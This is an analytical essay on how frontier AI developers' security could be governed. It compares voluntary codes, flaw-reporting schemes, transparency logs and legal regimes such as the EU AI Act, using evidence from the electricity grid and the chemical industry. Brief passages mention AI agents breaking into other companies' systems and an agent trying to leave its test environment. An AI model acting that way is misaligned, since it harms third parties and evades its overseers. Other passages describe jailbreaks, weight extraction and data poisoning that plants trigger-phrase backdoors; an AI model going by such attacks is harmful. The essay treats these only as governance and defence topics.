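By 2026 the field had so many guides that they contradicted one another. On 21 April the OWASP AI Exchange and the SANS Institute, a training organisation, brought several of the guides' publishers together to form MOSAIC (Multi-Organization Secure AI Coordination). Its press release (GlobeNewswire, 2026) lists NIST, the Cloud Security Alliance and the Coalition for Secure AI among the founding participants. Membership is open to any mature initiative. MOSAIC plans to agree on definitions of basic terms such as "safety", "security" and "risk", and the Exchange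 has supplied a shared taxonomy that links the requirements of different standards.

An auditor could use that taxonomy to see whether two standards require the same control on access to model weights. MOSAIC itself does no inspections. The experts behind Gekker and colleagues' agenda ranked a similar kind of work, an open collection of trusted tools and guidance, first for cost-effectiveness, but it was not in their top ten for importance. Good shared guidance is inexpensive, but developers do not have to follow it.

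### Protecting people who report flaws

Developers' terms of service often forbid the probing that finds flaws. A researcher who tests jailbreaks can lose her account and may fear a lawsuit under hacking or copyright law. In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law, but the policy doesn't stop a company from suing.

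*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard flaw report, disclosure programmes that protect researchers, and a way to pass reports on to everyone affected. Suppose a researcher finds a prompt that gets a model to help with a break-in. Her report would give the model's version, the steps to reproduce the result, the policy it violates and how often it happens. Frequency matters because a language model may give the forbidden answer in only three of ten attempts. The developer would promise not to sue her or close her account as long as she followed agreed rules, such as leaving other people's data alone. A coordinating centre would then warn other developers, since a prompt that works on one model often works on several.

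The Frontier Model Forum's members already share jailbreaks with each other, but an outside researcher can't tell whether her report to one company reached the others. A common centre for reports would solve that. The legal protection is less certain, because each developer would write its own promise and could define good faith narrowly. One developer's promise also wouldn't bind a cloud company whose systems she accessed incidentally.

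Open checking is limited because no sensible promise to outside researchers would allow them to break into the servers that hold the weights. An outsider who wants to test whether a single employee can copy the weights can study only the model's answers. She can't see the list of accounts, the approval records or a forgotten backup program, and adding more volunteers, however skilled, wouldn't change that.

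Researchers can occasionally learn something about a model's weights from its public service. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered one complete layer from each of two older OpenAI models for less than $20 by sending carefully chosen queries. They warned the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their services. But one layer is a small part of a model, and the researchers learned nothing about employees' access to the weights.

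### What AI developers could put in a log

Outsiders could check more if developers published fingerprints, or hashes, of their internal records. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling note that a log of this type can hold any form of digital data. A hash can commit a developer to the content of a confidential document without disclosing it. For short records, the developer must first add a secret random number, or outsiders could guess the text and check their guess against the hash. The table lists four things a developer could publish.

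| Entry in the log | What someone could later show | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Signed hash of a model's weights | Whether the model in service is the one an auditor tested | Where other copies are and who can reach them |
| Hash of each version of the security policy | Whether the company rewrote it after an incident | Whether staff follow it |
| Daily root of the record of access to the weights | Whether anyone altered or deleted old entries | Copying that never produced an entry |
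| Hash of a full audit report | Whether a copy given to a court or regulator is the original | Whether the auditor looked in the right places |

The daily root would address the problem that the investigators at DigiNotar could not overcome. If an intruder or an embarrassed manager changed last month's records, the records would no longer match the published roots. The auditor in the earlier example sampled 300 of 40,000 recorded reads of the weights, and she could confirm each one with at most 16 hashes.

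The model hash is harder to check than a certificate. A browser receives the certificate itself, but a customer who uses a model over the internet never receives the weights, so she can't calculate their hash. She would need either attestation, which is a signed statement from the hardware about what it is running, or an auditor who compares the files. Anyone who downloads an open model can check its hash at once.

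Somebody would also have to refuse developers that stay out of the log or break its rules. The blog Educated Guesswork observes that much of the value of transparency comes from combining it with the threat of distrust. Cloud companies are the nearest equivalent to browsers, since they could decline to run a model whose hash is missing from the log. But several have conflicts of interest, because Google and Amazon have invested in Anthropic, Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Google builds its own frontier models. Large customers have fewer conflicts, and a government could make logging a condition of its contracts, though it would be acting only for itself and not for a whole population of users, as Chrome does.

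Withdrawal would also be more disruptive than on the web. A website can buy a replacement certificate that does the same job, yet removing Symantec still took 21 months. A hospital that has built its software around one model can't swap it so easily, and there are few frontier developers to switch to. Customers would probably have to copy Google's gradual approach, first refusing a developer's new models and setting a later date to stop using the old ones.

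## The case for legal duties

A developer can stop cooperating with an industry body, a government partner or an auditor if it dislikes being checked. Supporters of legal duties think this weakens every voluntary arrangement. INPO could press a stubborn utility because the NRC could close its plants, and browser makers could force out Symantec because websites depend on browsers. On this view, companies may still write the rules and hire the auditors, but a law has to make them take part and punish those that cheat.

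### When cheating pays

Suppose a developer promises a safeguard, secretly leaves it out and saves $10 million. If it cares only about money, it will keep its promise only when

chance of detection × penalty > gain from cheating

With a 20 per cent chance of detection, the penalty must exceed $50 million, because 0.2 × $50 million = $10 million. If inspections raise the chance to 40 per cent, any penalty above $25 million is enough. If the chance is only 5 per cent, the penalty must exceed $200 million.

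A voluntary body can't take more from a member than membership is worth. If a security certificate brings a developer $15 million in business, and the chance of detection is 20 per cent, the threat of losing the certificate deters cheating only when the developer would gain less than $3 million from it. A legal penalty can be larger, because a developer can escape it only by giving up the country's market.

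Legal penalties can also be too small to deter violations. Mitch and colleagues sketch a possible American law, SAFE-AI, with example fines of $500,000 to $10 million for significant violations such as repeatedly failing to put core controls in place. If the chance of detection is 20 per cent, even a $10 million fine deters only violations that gain the developer less than $2 million. For critical violations, fines start at $10 million and might grow by $5 million a day until the developer fixes the problem. But the regulator would usually begin with a correction plan, giving the developer perhaps 30 days to repair a critical failure, and would fine it only if it missed the deadline. A developer that expects this grace period may have little reason to fix a failure before someone catches it.

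Regulators in the regimes that Mitch and colleagues studied were lenient because they mostly wanted companies to fix their security, and they reserved punishment for serious, repeated or wilful violations. The formula also leaves out engineers who would refuse to sign a false statement and customers who would leave after a scandal. It is most useful for showing that a high penalty achieves little if nobody checks for violations.

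### How the American grid got binding rules

In November 1965 a power failure that began in Ontario left more than 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States without electricity. In 1968 the industry founded NERC, now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, to write common standards. The standards were voluntary, and some utilities didn't follow them fully.

*Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model* (First and Faugust, 2025) recounts that by 1998, draft bills in Congress proposed a mandatory reliability system that the electricity industry would largely run itself. None had become law by 14 August 2003, when about 50 million people lost power in Ontario and the American Northeast and Midwest. NERC's president, Michehl Gent, told ENR (*Reliability Standards Fail Test And Investigators Ask Why*) that either somebody had broken the rules or the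 rules were wrong.

A joint American and Canadian task force found that FirstEnergy, the owner of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, had violated several of NERC's rules. The company had let trees grow into its high-voltage lines in Ohio, and its control room failed to notice for more than an hour that the alarm software had stopped working. NERC had no power to fine FirstEnergy for the violations.

The task force recommended binding standards, according to Hydro-Québec's *Reliability News No. 4*. NERC first rewrote its policies as 90 measurable standards, which took effect in April 2005 but were still voluntary. That August, the Energy Policy Act made compliance compulsory. NERC had lobbied for such powers itself, and under the new system the industry still drafts the rules:

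1. Experts from the industry draft a standard through NERC.
2. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves the standard or sends it back.
3. NERC and its regional partners check whether companies comply.
4. NERC can fine a company that doesn't, and FERC can review the fine.

The first mandatory standards took effect in June 2007, almost four years after the blackout. SAFA's founders originally wanted similar federal backing.

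The 2003 blackout is good evidence that a company could break voluntary rules without being penalised. It is much harder to tell how much the law has reduced blackouts. Under voluntary rules, the Northeast went almost 38 years between its two largest blackouts, so even two decades without another would prove little. Letting industry draft the rules may also make them weaker. Mitch and colleagues cite a 2019 federal review that found the grid's cybersecurity standards didn't fully cover the practices a leading standards organisation recommended.

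### Why the Pentagon stopped taking contractors' word

American defence contractors had binding security duties for years before anyone routinely checked whether they were meeting them. A clause in the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), the Defense Department's contracting rules, required companies that held sensitive but unclassified information to protect it by applying 110 requirements from NIST. The companies declared their own compliance.

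In July 2019 the Pentagon's Inspector General published an audit of nine contractors. According to a summary by PubKGroup, the failings included not scanning networks for vulnerabilities and not fixing serious ones. Nine companies are too few to show how common such failings were. But the health department, which at first relied mainly on self-assessment for the rules on patient records, found widespread noncompliance when it began to audit a sample of organisations.

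The contractors could already lose valuable contracts, but with almost nobody checking, a false or careless declaration carried little risk.

In 2019 the department announced the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), a scheme meant to move away from "self-attestation", according to the final rule in the Federal Register (2024). CMMC has three levels. At Level 1, contractors with less sensitive information still assess themselves each year against 15 requirements. Level 2 applies all 110 requirements, and the department decides from the sensitivity of the information whether a contractor may assess itself or must hire an outside assessor. At Level 3, government assessors do the work. In September 2025, six years after the announcement, a further rule made the required level a condition of the contract (Corporate Compliance Insights, *US Finalizes CMMC Rule*).

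The department then authorised assessment companies without effectively applying its own procedures for checking that they met every requirement, according to Reuters' *DoD audit flags weaknesses in cybersecurity certification vetting, heightening compliance risks* (2026). The underlying report, the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD’s Process for Authorizing Third-Party Organizations* (2025), lists five recommendations as unresolved because officials disagreed with them or didn't fully address them.

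A law on AI security could repeat the Pentagon's original mistake by only requiring developers to declare each year that no single employee can copy their models' weights. A false declaration might become an offence, but outsiders would still have little evidence beyond the declaration itself.

### RAND's comparison of four models

SAFE-AI would require the largest developers to register their models and report how much computation they used to train them. Those whose training exceeded 10²⁶ operations would also face regular audits and test attacks by government hackers. All developers covered by the law would have to report serious security incidents within 72 hours. The regulator could also protect employees who reported violations and, in severe cases, halt training.

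Mitch and colleagues compare this law with three weaker models. In one, federal agencies could buy AI only from developers that had passed a security review. This would need new purchasing rules but no new statute. The other two are the voluntary certification body described earlier and self-regulation with government help.

| Model | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
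| Law enforced by a regulator | High | High | Heavy |
| Security review for federal suppliers | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Medium-low | Medium-low | Light |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Light |

Even the "high" rating has limits, because SAFE-AI's requirements would generally aim for SL3 and SL4, while defending against the most capable states requires SL5. The purchasing model requires SL5 for AI models that handle secret intelligence, but a developer could avoid this requirement by not selling to the agencies concerned.

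The ratings are reasoned judgements, because the data couldn't show which regimes protect best. Mitch and colleagues also interviewed few current employees of AI developers. Their report refers to seven existing regimes, but its first table lists eight. That table includes the federal programme for approving cloud services, which is missing from the later comparison.

Government runs six of the eight regimes, shares the electricity regime with industry, and leaves only payment cards entirely to an industry body. That one example is weak evidence of what industries can do alone. The government regimes also had many failures, including the contractors' false assurances, so a law would deserve its "high" rating for compliance only if the regulator had the staff to enforce it.

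### The European Union's law and its voluntary code

The European Union's AI Act already covers the security of frontier models. Since August 2025 it has imposed duties on companies that offer general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Developers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ operations, have additional duties. They must test their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their physical infrastructure from attack.

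The European Commission gained the power to fine these developers on 2 August 2026. The maximum is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million. If the chance of detection were 20 per cent, that fine would deter cheating worth up to €120 million, far more than SAFE-AI's example fines would deter.

The Act leaves much of the detail to a code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the EU published in July 2025. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains that the code gives companies a way to show compliance but doesn't replace the law or exempt anyone from it. Signing is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral have signed. Meta refused in 2025, but it has the same legal duties and must show compliance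 another way. Signatories are expected to state which attackers they protect against, including insiders, so a signatory should be able to explain how it stops a lone employee from copying its weights.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets one of its commitments with the methods lawyers use for statutes. It describes signatories as "required" to decide who oversees risks, who owns them, who monitors them and who provides assurance.

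Earlier in 2026, the Commission could not yet enforce the Act, and The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* observed that regulators depended on whatever access companies volunteered. OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model with advanced hacking abilities, while EU institutions struggled to get access to Anthropic's Mythos. A Commission spokesman said that once the AI Office had its enforcement powers, it would secure access to Mythos if needed, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

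The Commission can now demand information, evaluate a model itself if the answers are inadequate, and ultimately order a company to withdraw the model from the market. It first requested information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes the requests on security, which asked how companies guard their models against physical, human and AI-related risks and how they use outside evaluators.

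On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about their agents' break-ins. Its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said that both companies had filed reports but that the Commission still lacked a full picture and had learned of some incidents from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about how far the Act applies in these cases. One difficulty may be that the Act's duties apply to models on the European market, while some of the agents were taking part in the companies' own tests.

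The EU may also be relying too heavily on what companies declare, much as the Pentagon did before CMMC. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers write that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing use and test results.

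### What a law would cost

Opponents of legal duties worry most about small companies. Many firms with fewer than 50 employees say the security rules for defence contractors keep them out of the market. SAFE-AI would require yearly audits once training reaches 10²³ operations. GPT-3 took about three times that many in 2020, so a start-up that trained a similar model today would need an audit every year. Even the most limited audit that Brundage and colleagues describe costs at least $300,000. Legal duties could also delay large developers while foreign rivals work under looser rules. Ten years after the grid standards became mandatory, Power Magazine was still asking in *Where Are We After 10 Years of Bulk Electric System Reliability Standards?* whether the benefits justified the costs.

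Rules also go out of date. A federal review in 2020 found that the Department of Homeland Security hadn't updated its cybersecurity guidance for high-risk chemical plants in more than a decade, and some plants no longer found it relevant. AI changes faster. A law that copied RAND's list of measures in 2024 would have covered theft of model weights but not the agents that broke into other companies two years later. Governments can also be late with their first rules. The EU has postponed its requirements for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 and August 2028, partly because the technical standards weren't ready (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026).

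Expertise is also scarce. The EU's AI Office has more than 140 staff, of whom just over 40 work in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of them have technical backgrounds, but the unit has to oversee developers on several continents.

Supporters respond to the concern about small companies by proposing a higher threshold. A law with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would apply mainly to companies that already spend billions on computing. To keep the rules current, legislators could specify only the required outcomes and let experts outside government work out the methods. Industry experts draft NERC's standards, and independent experts drafted the EU's code. Outside auditors could supply much of the expertise.

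But rules that set only outcomes are harder to enforce. An inspector can easily check whether two named people approved an export of weights. To judge whether a developer's own method is as good, she needs to understand the whole system, and another expert may reasonably disagree with her. Mitch and colleagues warn that this oversight is difficult to extend to many companies. It is more realistic for a handful of frontier developers, provided the regulator can hire enough people who could otherwise work for them.

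## Do companies keep voluntary promises?

Supporters of industry bodies and voluntary partnerships expect most companies to keep their word, because a broken promise damages their reputation and invites regulation. Supporters of legal duties expect companies to keep only the promises that cost them little. The best evidence on who is right comes from the chemical industry. Since 1987 American chemical plants have had to report how much of each listed toxic substance they release, and nobody has a comparable record for AI security. Economists can use the plants' reports to compare companies that adopted the industry's voluntary code with companies that didn't.

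### What Responsible Care asked of its members

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Americans blamed the whole chemical industry, and the share with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. Jennifer Nash, who studies trade associations' environmental codes, observes that such codes appear in industries the public considers untrustworthy or inherently unsafe. The Chemical Manufacturers Association created one, Responsible Care, in 1989 and required every member to adopt it.

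*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes a code with ten principles and more than 100 management practices. The code specified what companies should organise but not how much pollution they should cut. A company could meet the requirement for continuing reductions by phasing out a solvent or by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. A board member of the industry association called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the code, but it had never done so.

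### Dirtier companies joined more often

King and Lenox compared 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, using data from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of rubbing alcohol. They estimated what a plant of a given size and line of business would normally emit, and measured how far each plant's emissions were above or below that figure.

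Large companies and those with well-known names were more likely to belong to the programme, as they had more to lose from the industry's bad reputation. Companies whose plants emitted more than the norm were also more likely to belong. They were more likely to face lawsuits and campaigns, and membership let them say that they followed accepted practice.

Economists call this problem adverse selection. When a scheme's organizers can't tell good members from bad ones, the scheme tends to attract the bad ones. For example, a security badge for AI developers might cost $3 million a year, with nobody checking the developers' security. A developer with strong security already wins most of the customers who care about it, so the badge would bring in only $2 million of extra business and the developer stays out. A developer with weak security has been losing those customers, so the badge would bring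 in $8 million and the developer joins.

Now suppose the badge requires an outside test, and the weak developer would have to spend $10 million on repairs to pass. Its total cost rises to $13 million, probably more than the badge is worth to it. The strong developer passes without repairs. Customers now have more reason to trust the badge, so it might bring the strong developer $5 million, enough to make joining worthwhile.

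*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses two further problems. Members may make less effort once the badge protects them (moral hazard), and companies that stay out may still benefit when others improve the industry's reputation (free riding).

From 1990 to 1996, members of the Responsible Care programme reduced their emissions, relative to similar plants, more slowly than non-members did. The gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for permanent differences between companies, but that estimate of the programme's effect relied only on the few companies that joined or left during those years. The evidence that the programme failed to speed up improvement is therefore stronger than the evidence that it did harm.

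The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions as a whole fell by nearly half over the study period. After 1990 the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members but by only about 2 points among members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned campaigners' attention to the companies outside it. They also acknowledge that members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

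### Pollution rose, but accidents fell

Comparing members with non-members is difficult because companies choose whether to join. If a company joins because it expects trouble in cutting its emissions, a simple comparison can make the programme look responsible for a problem that already existed. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger addressed this by looking for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were studying. For example, local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might persuade Dow to join, but wouldn't directly change what a Dow plant in Louisiana emits. If the Louisiana plant then pollutes more than similar plants whose owners didn't join, the programme is a more plausible cause.

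The 2013 version covers 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. On average, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so this increase offset more than three years of that decline. An earlier version, which covered fewer plants, found increases of 7 to 9 per cent, but only in some of its calculations. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but neither version found that membership reduced pollution on average.

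The same two economists found a very different result for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a 69 per cent reduction. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Even on that estimate, the programme avoided losses of $180 million a year.

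One likely reason the same companies, under the same code, prevented accidents but not pollution is that an explosion destroys a company's own equipment and injures its own staff, while routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours. Managers already want to avoid explosions, so a code that teaches them how can work without penalties.

### What changed when outsiders had to certify

Starting in 2005, the association responded to criticism by requiring outside auditors to certify its members. If a lack of checks had been the main weakness, members' performance should then have improved relative to non-members'.

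Two studies tested this by comparing the change in members' results after 2005 with the change at other chemical plants over the same period. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) used data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically discernible average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) covered 1,136 plants and found no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents. Both studies may have missed a small benefit, but they probably would have detected a large one.

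What the auditors checked may explain the disappointing result. In a conference paper that preceded the 2019 article, Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) explain that auditors visited a company's headquarters and a sample of its plants to confirm that it had a system for setting goals, assessing progress and correcting problems. The certificate didn't require any particular level of emissions. An AI auditor doing the equivalent would confirm that a developer has a policy on access to its model weights, a committee that reviews it and a schedule for updating it, but wouldn't ask a tester to try to copy the weights.

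Another possible explanation is that the law made non-members do many of the same things. By 2002 it required 75 per cent of the activities in the original code, up from 13 per cent in 1988. Vidovic and her colleagues also cite two studies in which plants certified under ISO 14001, the international standard that served as a model for Responsible Care's audits, cut pollution more than uncertified plants. The chemical evidence is a reason to look closely at what an outside auditor tests, but it doesn't show that outside audits are useless.

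### Expulsion and a watching regulator

A scheme can make its badge harder to abuse by expelling members. Michael Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared four trade-association programmes in 2003 to see which kinds of company they attracted. Other researchers usually read the comparison as evidence that a believable threat of expulsion helps to keep poor performers out. The threat's effect is hard to isolate, though, because there were only four programmes and they differed in many other ways. Responsible Care's rules allowed expulsion from the start, but the association never expelled anyone, so members had little reason to fear it.

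Expulsion can be awkward for security because the association can no longer monitor the company that most needs watching. King and Lenox think an industry may need what they call informed outsiders, who can investigate individual companies and have no stake in protecting them. Their examples are regulators (such as the nuclear regulator behind INPO), independent certifiers, campaign groups and the press.

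Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial plants that had promised to police their own compliance with environmental law. Plants were more likely to follow through when regulators kept a close watch on them and their competitors, and when they had made the promise without an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can draw on companies' willingness to behave well but can't replace enforcement.

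Their results suggest that a government should keep monitoring companies after it obtains a promise from them. If it inspects less because of the promise, it removes one of the conditions under which companies tend to keep their word, and it gives the most relief to the companies with the worst records.

King later drew similar lessons in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*. He thinks effective programmes face outside pressure from campaigners or a possible law, have impartial checks on compliance, and give members a forum where they can revise the rules.

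### Scoring the 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September and Apple followed in 2024. They promised, among other things, to test models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks and protect unreleased model weights. The White House did not set up a way to monitor whether the companies kept their promises.

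In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) assessed whether companies had kept their commitments, using what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, each based on a passage in the original text. A company got a point only if its own published documents showed that it had done what the passage described. Press reports and leaks didn't count. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 scores. The whole team discussed the scores on which the two disagreed.

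The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI did best with 83 per cent and Apple worst with 13 per cent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, with an average of 74 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the other ten companies. This looks like the opposite of adverse selection, although the Forum's members are also the companies that publish most about their models, and some would probably have scored well without joining.

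Protection of model weights had the lowest average score, 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero. The table gives the answers to the three questions based on this commitment for the five companies with clear points.

| Company | Describes secure handling of weights | Describes a programme to detect insider threats | Says it limits access to staff who need it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes | No | No |
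| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | No |
| Google | No | No | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Yes |

Wang and colleagues say in their text that the data company Palantir scored zero, but their detailed scores give it full marks. If the detailed scores are right, the average rises to 23 per cent and the number of companies scoring zero falls to ten. Either way, most of the companies had published nothing that earned a point.

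A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights. The companies had promised to protect their weights but not to publish how, and a company may reasonably keep some details from attackers. Anthropic didn't earn the point for limited access because its policy discussed tools for managing access but didn't specifically say that they restricted access to the weights. Some of the companies hardly develop models, so the promise meant little for them. Still, on each question at least one company earned a point, so the others could probably have said more without helping attackers.

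The high scores also need to be read with care. A developer could earn all three points on weight security by publishing accurate descriptions of its rules, even if an employee could still copy the weights through a forgotten backup program. Companies that made no audio or video models also received full marks for the promise to label such material. Anthropic got four of its 24 points this way. Without those four questions, its score would be 77 per cent instead of 80.

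A more basic limit is that Wang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the commitments had changed anyone's behaviour. All 16 companies had signed, so they couldn't compare members with non-members as the chemical studies did. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state exactly what a company must do and what evidence would show that it has done it. They also recommend fitting commitments to each company's business and requiring regular public reports.

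### What has changed since 2024

Some of the scores would probably be higher today. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with government, but Google DeepMind and Microsoft have since signed testing agreements that might earn them the point too. A company that tells the public nothing about its weights may still have answered the European Commission's questions about security. The Accord, the latest set of promises to the White House, at least has the deadlines and outside auditors that the 2023 commitments lacked.

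Companies have weakened other promises. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards could not keep up with them. The pledge attracted attention because keeping it would have required a sacrifice from the company. Anthropic rewrote the policy in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company had dropped the pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

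The new condition makes commercial sense, because a developer that pauses alone may fall behind its rivals. But it means the pledge no longer applies in a close race, when developers have the strongest reasons to cut corners. If every developer adopted the same condition, none would be bound to pause unless it was clearly ahead.

Anthropic made the change openly, unlike a chemical company that signed a code and quietly ignored it. The revised policy also relies on published risk reports, which outsiders can criticise, as METR did in May. But customers who had relied on the original pledge could not enforce it. A scorecard can fail to show this kind of change, because a company that rewrites a promise can still score full marks for keeping the new one.

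### From chemical plants to model weights

The accident study is the more encouraging comparison for theft of model weights, because a developer whose weights are stolen loses valuable property, much as a chemical company loses a plant in an explosion. The developer therefore has its own reasons to follow good advice. The expensive defences against foreign states are more like pollution control, since much of their benefit goes to outsiders. The same is true of limits on AI agents that might break into other organisations' systems, because the victim has to deal with the break-in, while the agents' developer suffers embarrassment and perhaps legal trouble.

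A general code is also less dependable against attackers than against accidents at a chemical plant. A plant that follows 95 of 100 good practices will usually be safer than one that follows 50, but a thief can target the five that an AI developer has neglected.

Theft is also much harder to study than pollution. Economists could compare thousands of plants that reported emissions every year. If six frontier developers each had a 5 per cent chance of having their weights stolen in a given year, they would suffer about three thefts in a decade. A programme that cut the risk by 69 per cent, the more favourable estimate for chemical accidents, would reduce this to about one. Nobody could tell from so few cases whether the programme had worked or the developers had been lucky.

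A voluntary AI security body would therefore have to test its members' defences directly, as in the earlier example of the dummy file, because it can't wait for their theft records to show whether they keep their promises. The findings on certification suggest that it should require this test before awarding a badge, even to a developer with excellent written policies. The findings on expulsion and regulatory scrutiny suggest that it should also be willing to withdraw the badge, and that a regulator should keep watching the developers that lose it or never apply.

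## Will companies report their own failures?

Thefts of model weights are too rare for a security body to learn much from them, but near misses are probably far more common. An engineer might find a stray copy of the weights on a test server before a thief does, or a monitor might stop an agent trying to leave its test environment. If developers told one another about near misses, each could look for the same fault in its own systems. But outsiders rarely learn of one unless the company decides to tell them.

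### Why companies stay silent

If a company reports a weakness and later suffers a breach, the people harmed can use the report in court to show that the company knew about the weakness. Customers may think less of the company than of a rival that had the same problem and said nothing. The rival's engineers may learn something useful from the technical details. Lawyers also worry that regular exchanges of information between competitors could look like collusion.

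Talking to peers can also create legal obligations. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes information sharing, a continuing multi-way exchange, from incident reporting, a formal notice to an authority within a set period. It warns against sharing schemes that trigger reporting duties by accident. The Forum is an industry body whose members would benefit from keeping the two apart, but the concern is reasonable. An engineer probably won't ask a counterpart about a strange log entry if the question might start a 72-hour deadline.

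Suppose six developers each have one near miss a year. Reporting it costs a developer $3 million in legal fees, damage to its reputation and help to rivals, and saves each of the other five $1 million. If all six report, each gains $5 million from the others' reports and pays $3 million for its own, a net gain of $2 million. But a developer that stays silent while the others report keeps the full $5 million. Whatever the others do, each developer is $3 million better off staying silent, so all six may stay silent and gain nothing.

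One solution is to send warnings only to companies that contribute. A developer that stayed silent would then lose $5 million to save $3 million, although some might send trivial reports to stay on the list. Another is to make reporting cheaper and more useful for the reporting company. If confidentiality cut the cost to $500,000 and the recipients gave advice worth $1 million, a developer would gain by reporting even if nobody else did.

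### How an ISAC handles a report

An Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC) is a member organisation through which companies in one sector warn each other about threats. In 1998 the Clinton administration encouraged critical infrastructure industries to form ISACs, and banks opened one the following year. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked information and incident sharing second in importance among all the priorities for AI security, and sixth for cost-effectiveness.

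Poisoned training data shows why AI developers might want one. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, cite an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger phrase sets off, in models of very different sizes. Developers collect much of their training data from the same public websites. If one of them finds 250 such documents in a public code repository, the others may already have copied them. An ISAC would typically handle its report like this:

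1. The developer submits the documents' location and a description of the trigger through a secure website. It says whether the ISAC may name it and how widely the information may travel. Many centres use the Traffic Light Protocol for this, with labels that run from red, for the immediate recipients only, to clear, for anyone.
2. The ISAC's analysts check that the threat is real, ask the developer questions and look for similar reports from other members.
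3. They remove the developer's name and any details that would identify it, such as the name of an unreleased model.
4. They send members an alert that explains how to find the documents and how urgent the problem is.
5. Members search their own training data and tell the ISAC what they find, so that it can update the alert.

The third step is harder in AI than in banking. A bank can stay anonymous among thousands of others, but only about six companies train the largest models, so their engineers may guess which company a report came from by the kind of agent or the size of the computing cluster. The ISAC also cannot tell a member that had no incidents from one that hid its incidents.

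### What the 2015 Act protects

In the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, Congress tried to remove the main legal reasons for silence. The Act covers technical information about threats and defences, such as the internet address an attack came from or the software flaw it used. If a company shares such information in the way the Act prescribes:

- nobody can sue it for having shared the information;
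- it can exchange the information with competitors without breaking federal antitrust law;
- agencies that receive the information can't release it under the Freedom of Information Act;
- regulators can't use the information to take action against the company's lawful activities;
- the company keeps any trade-secret protection or legal privilege that the information had.

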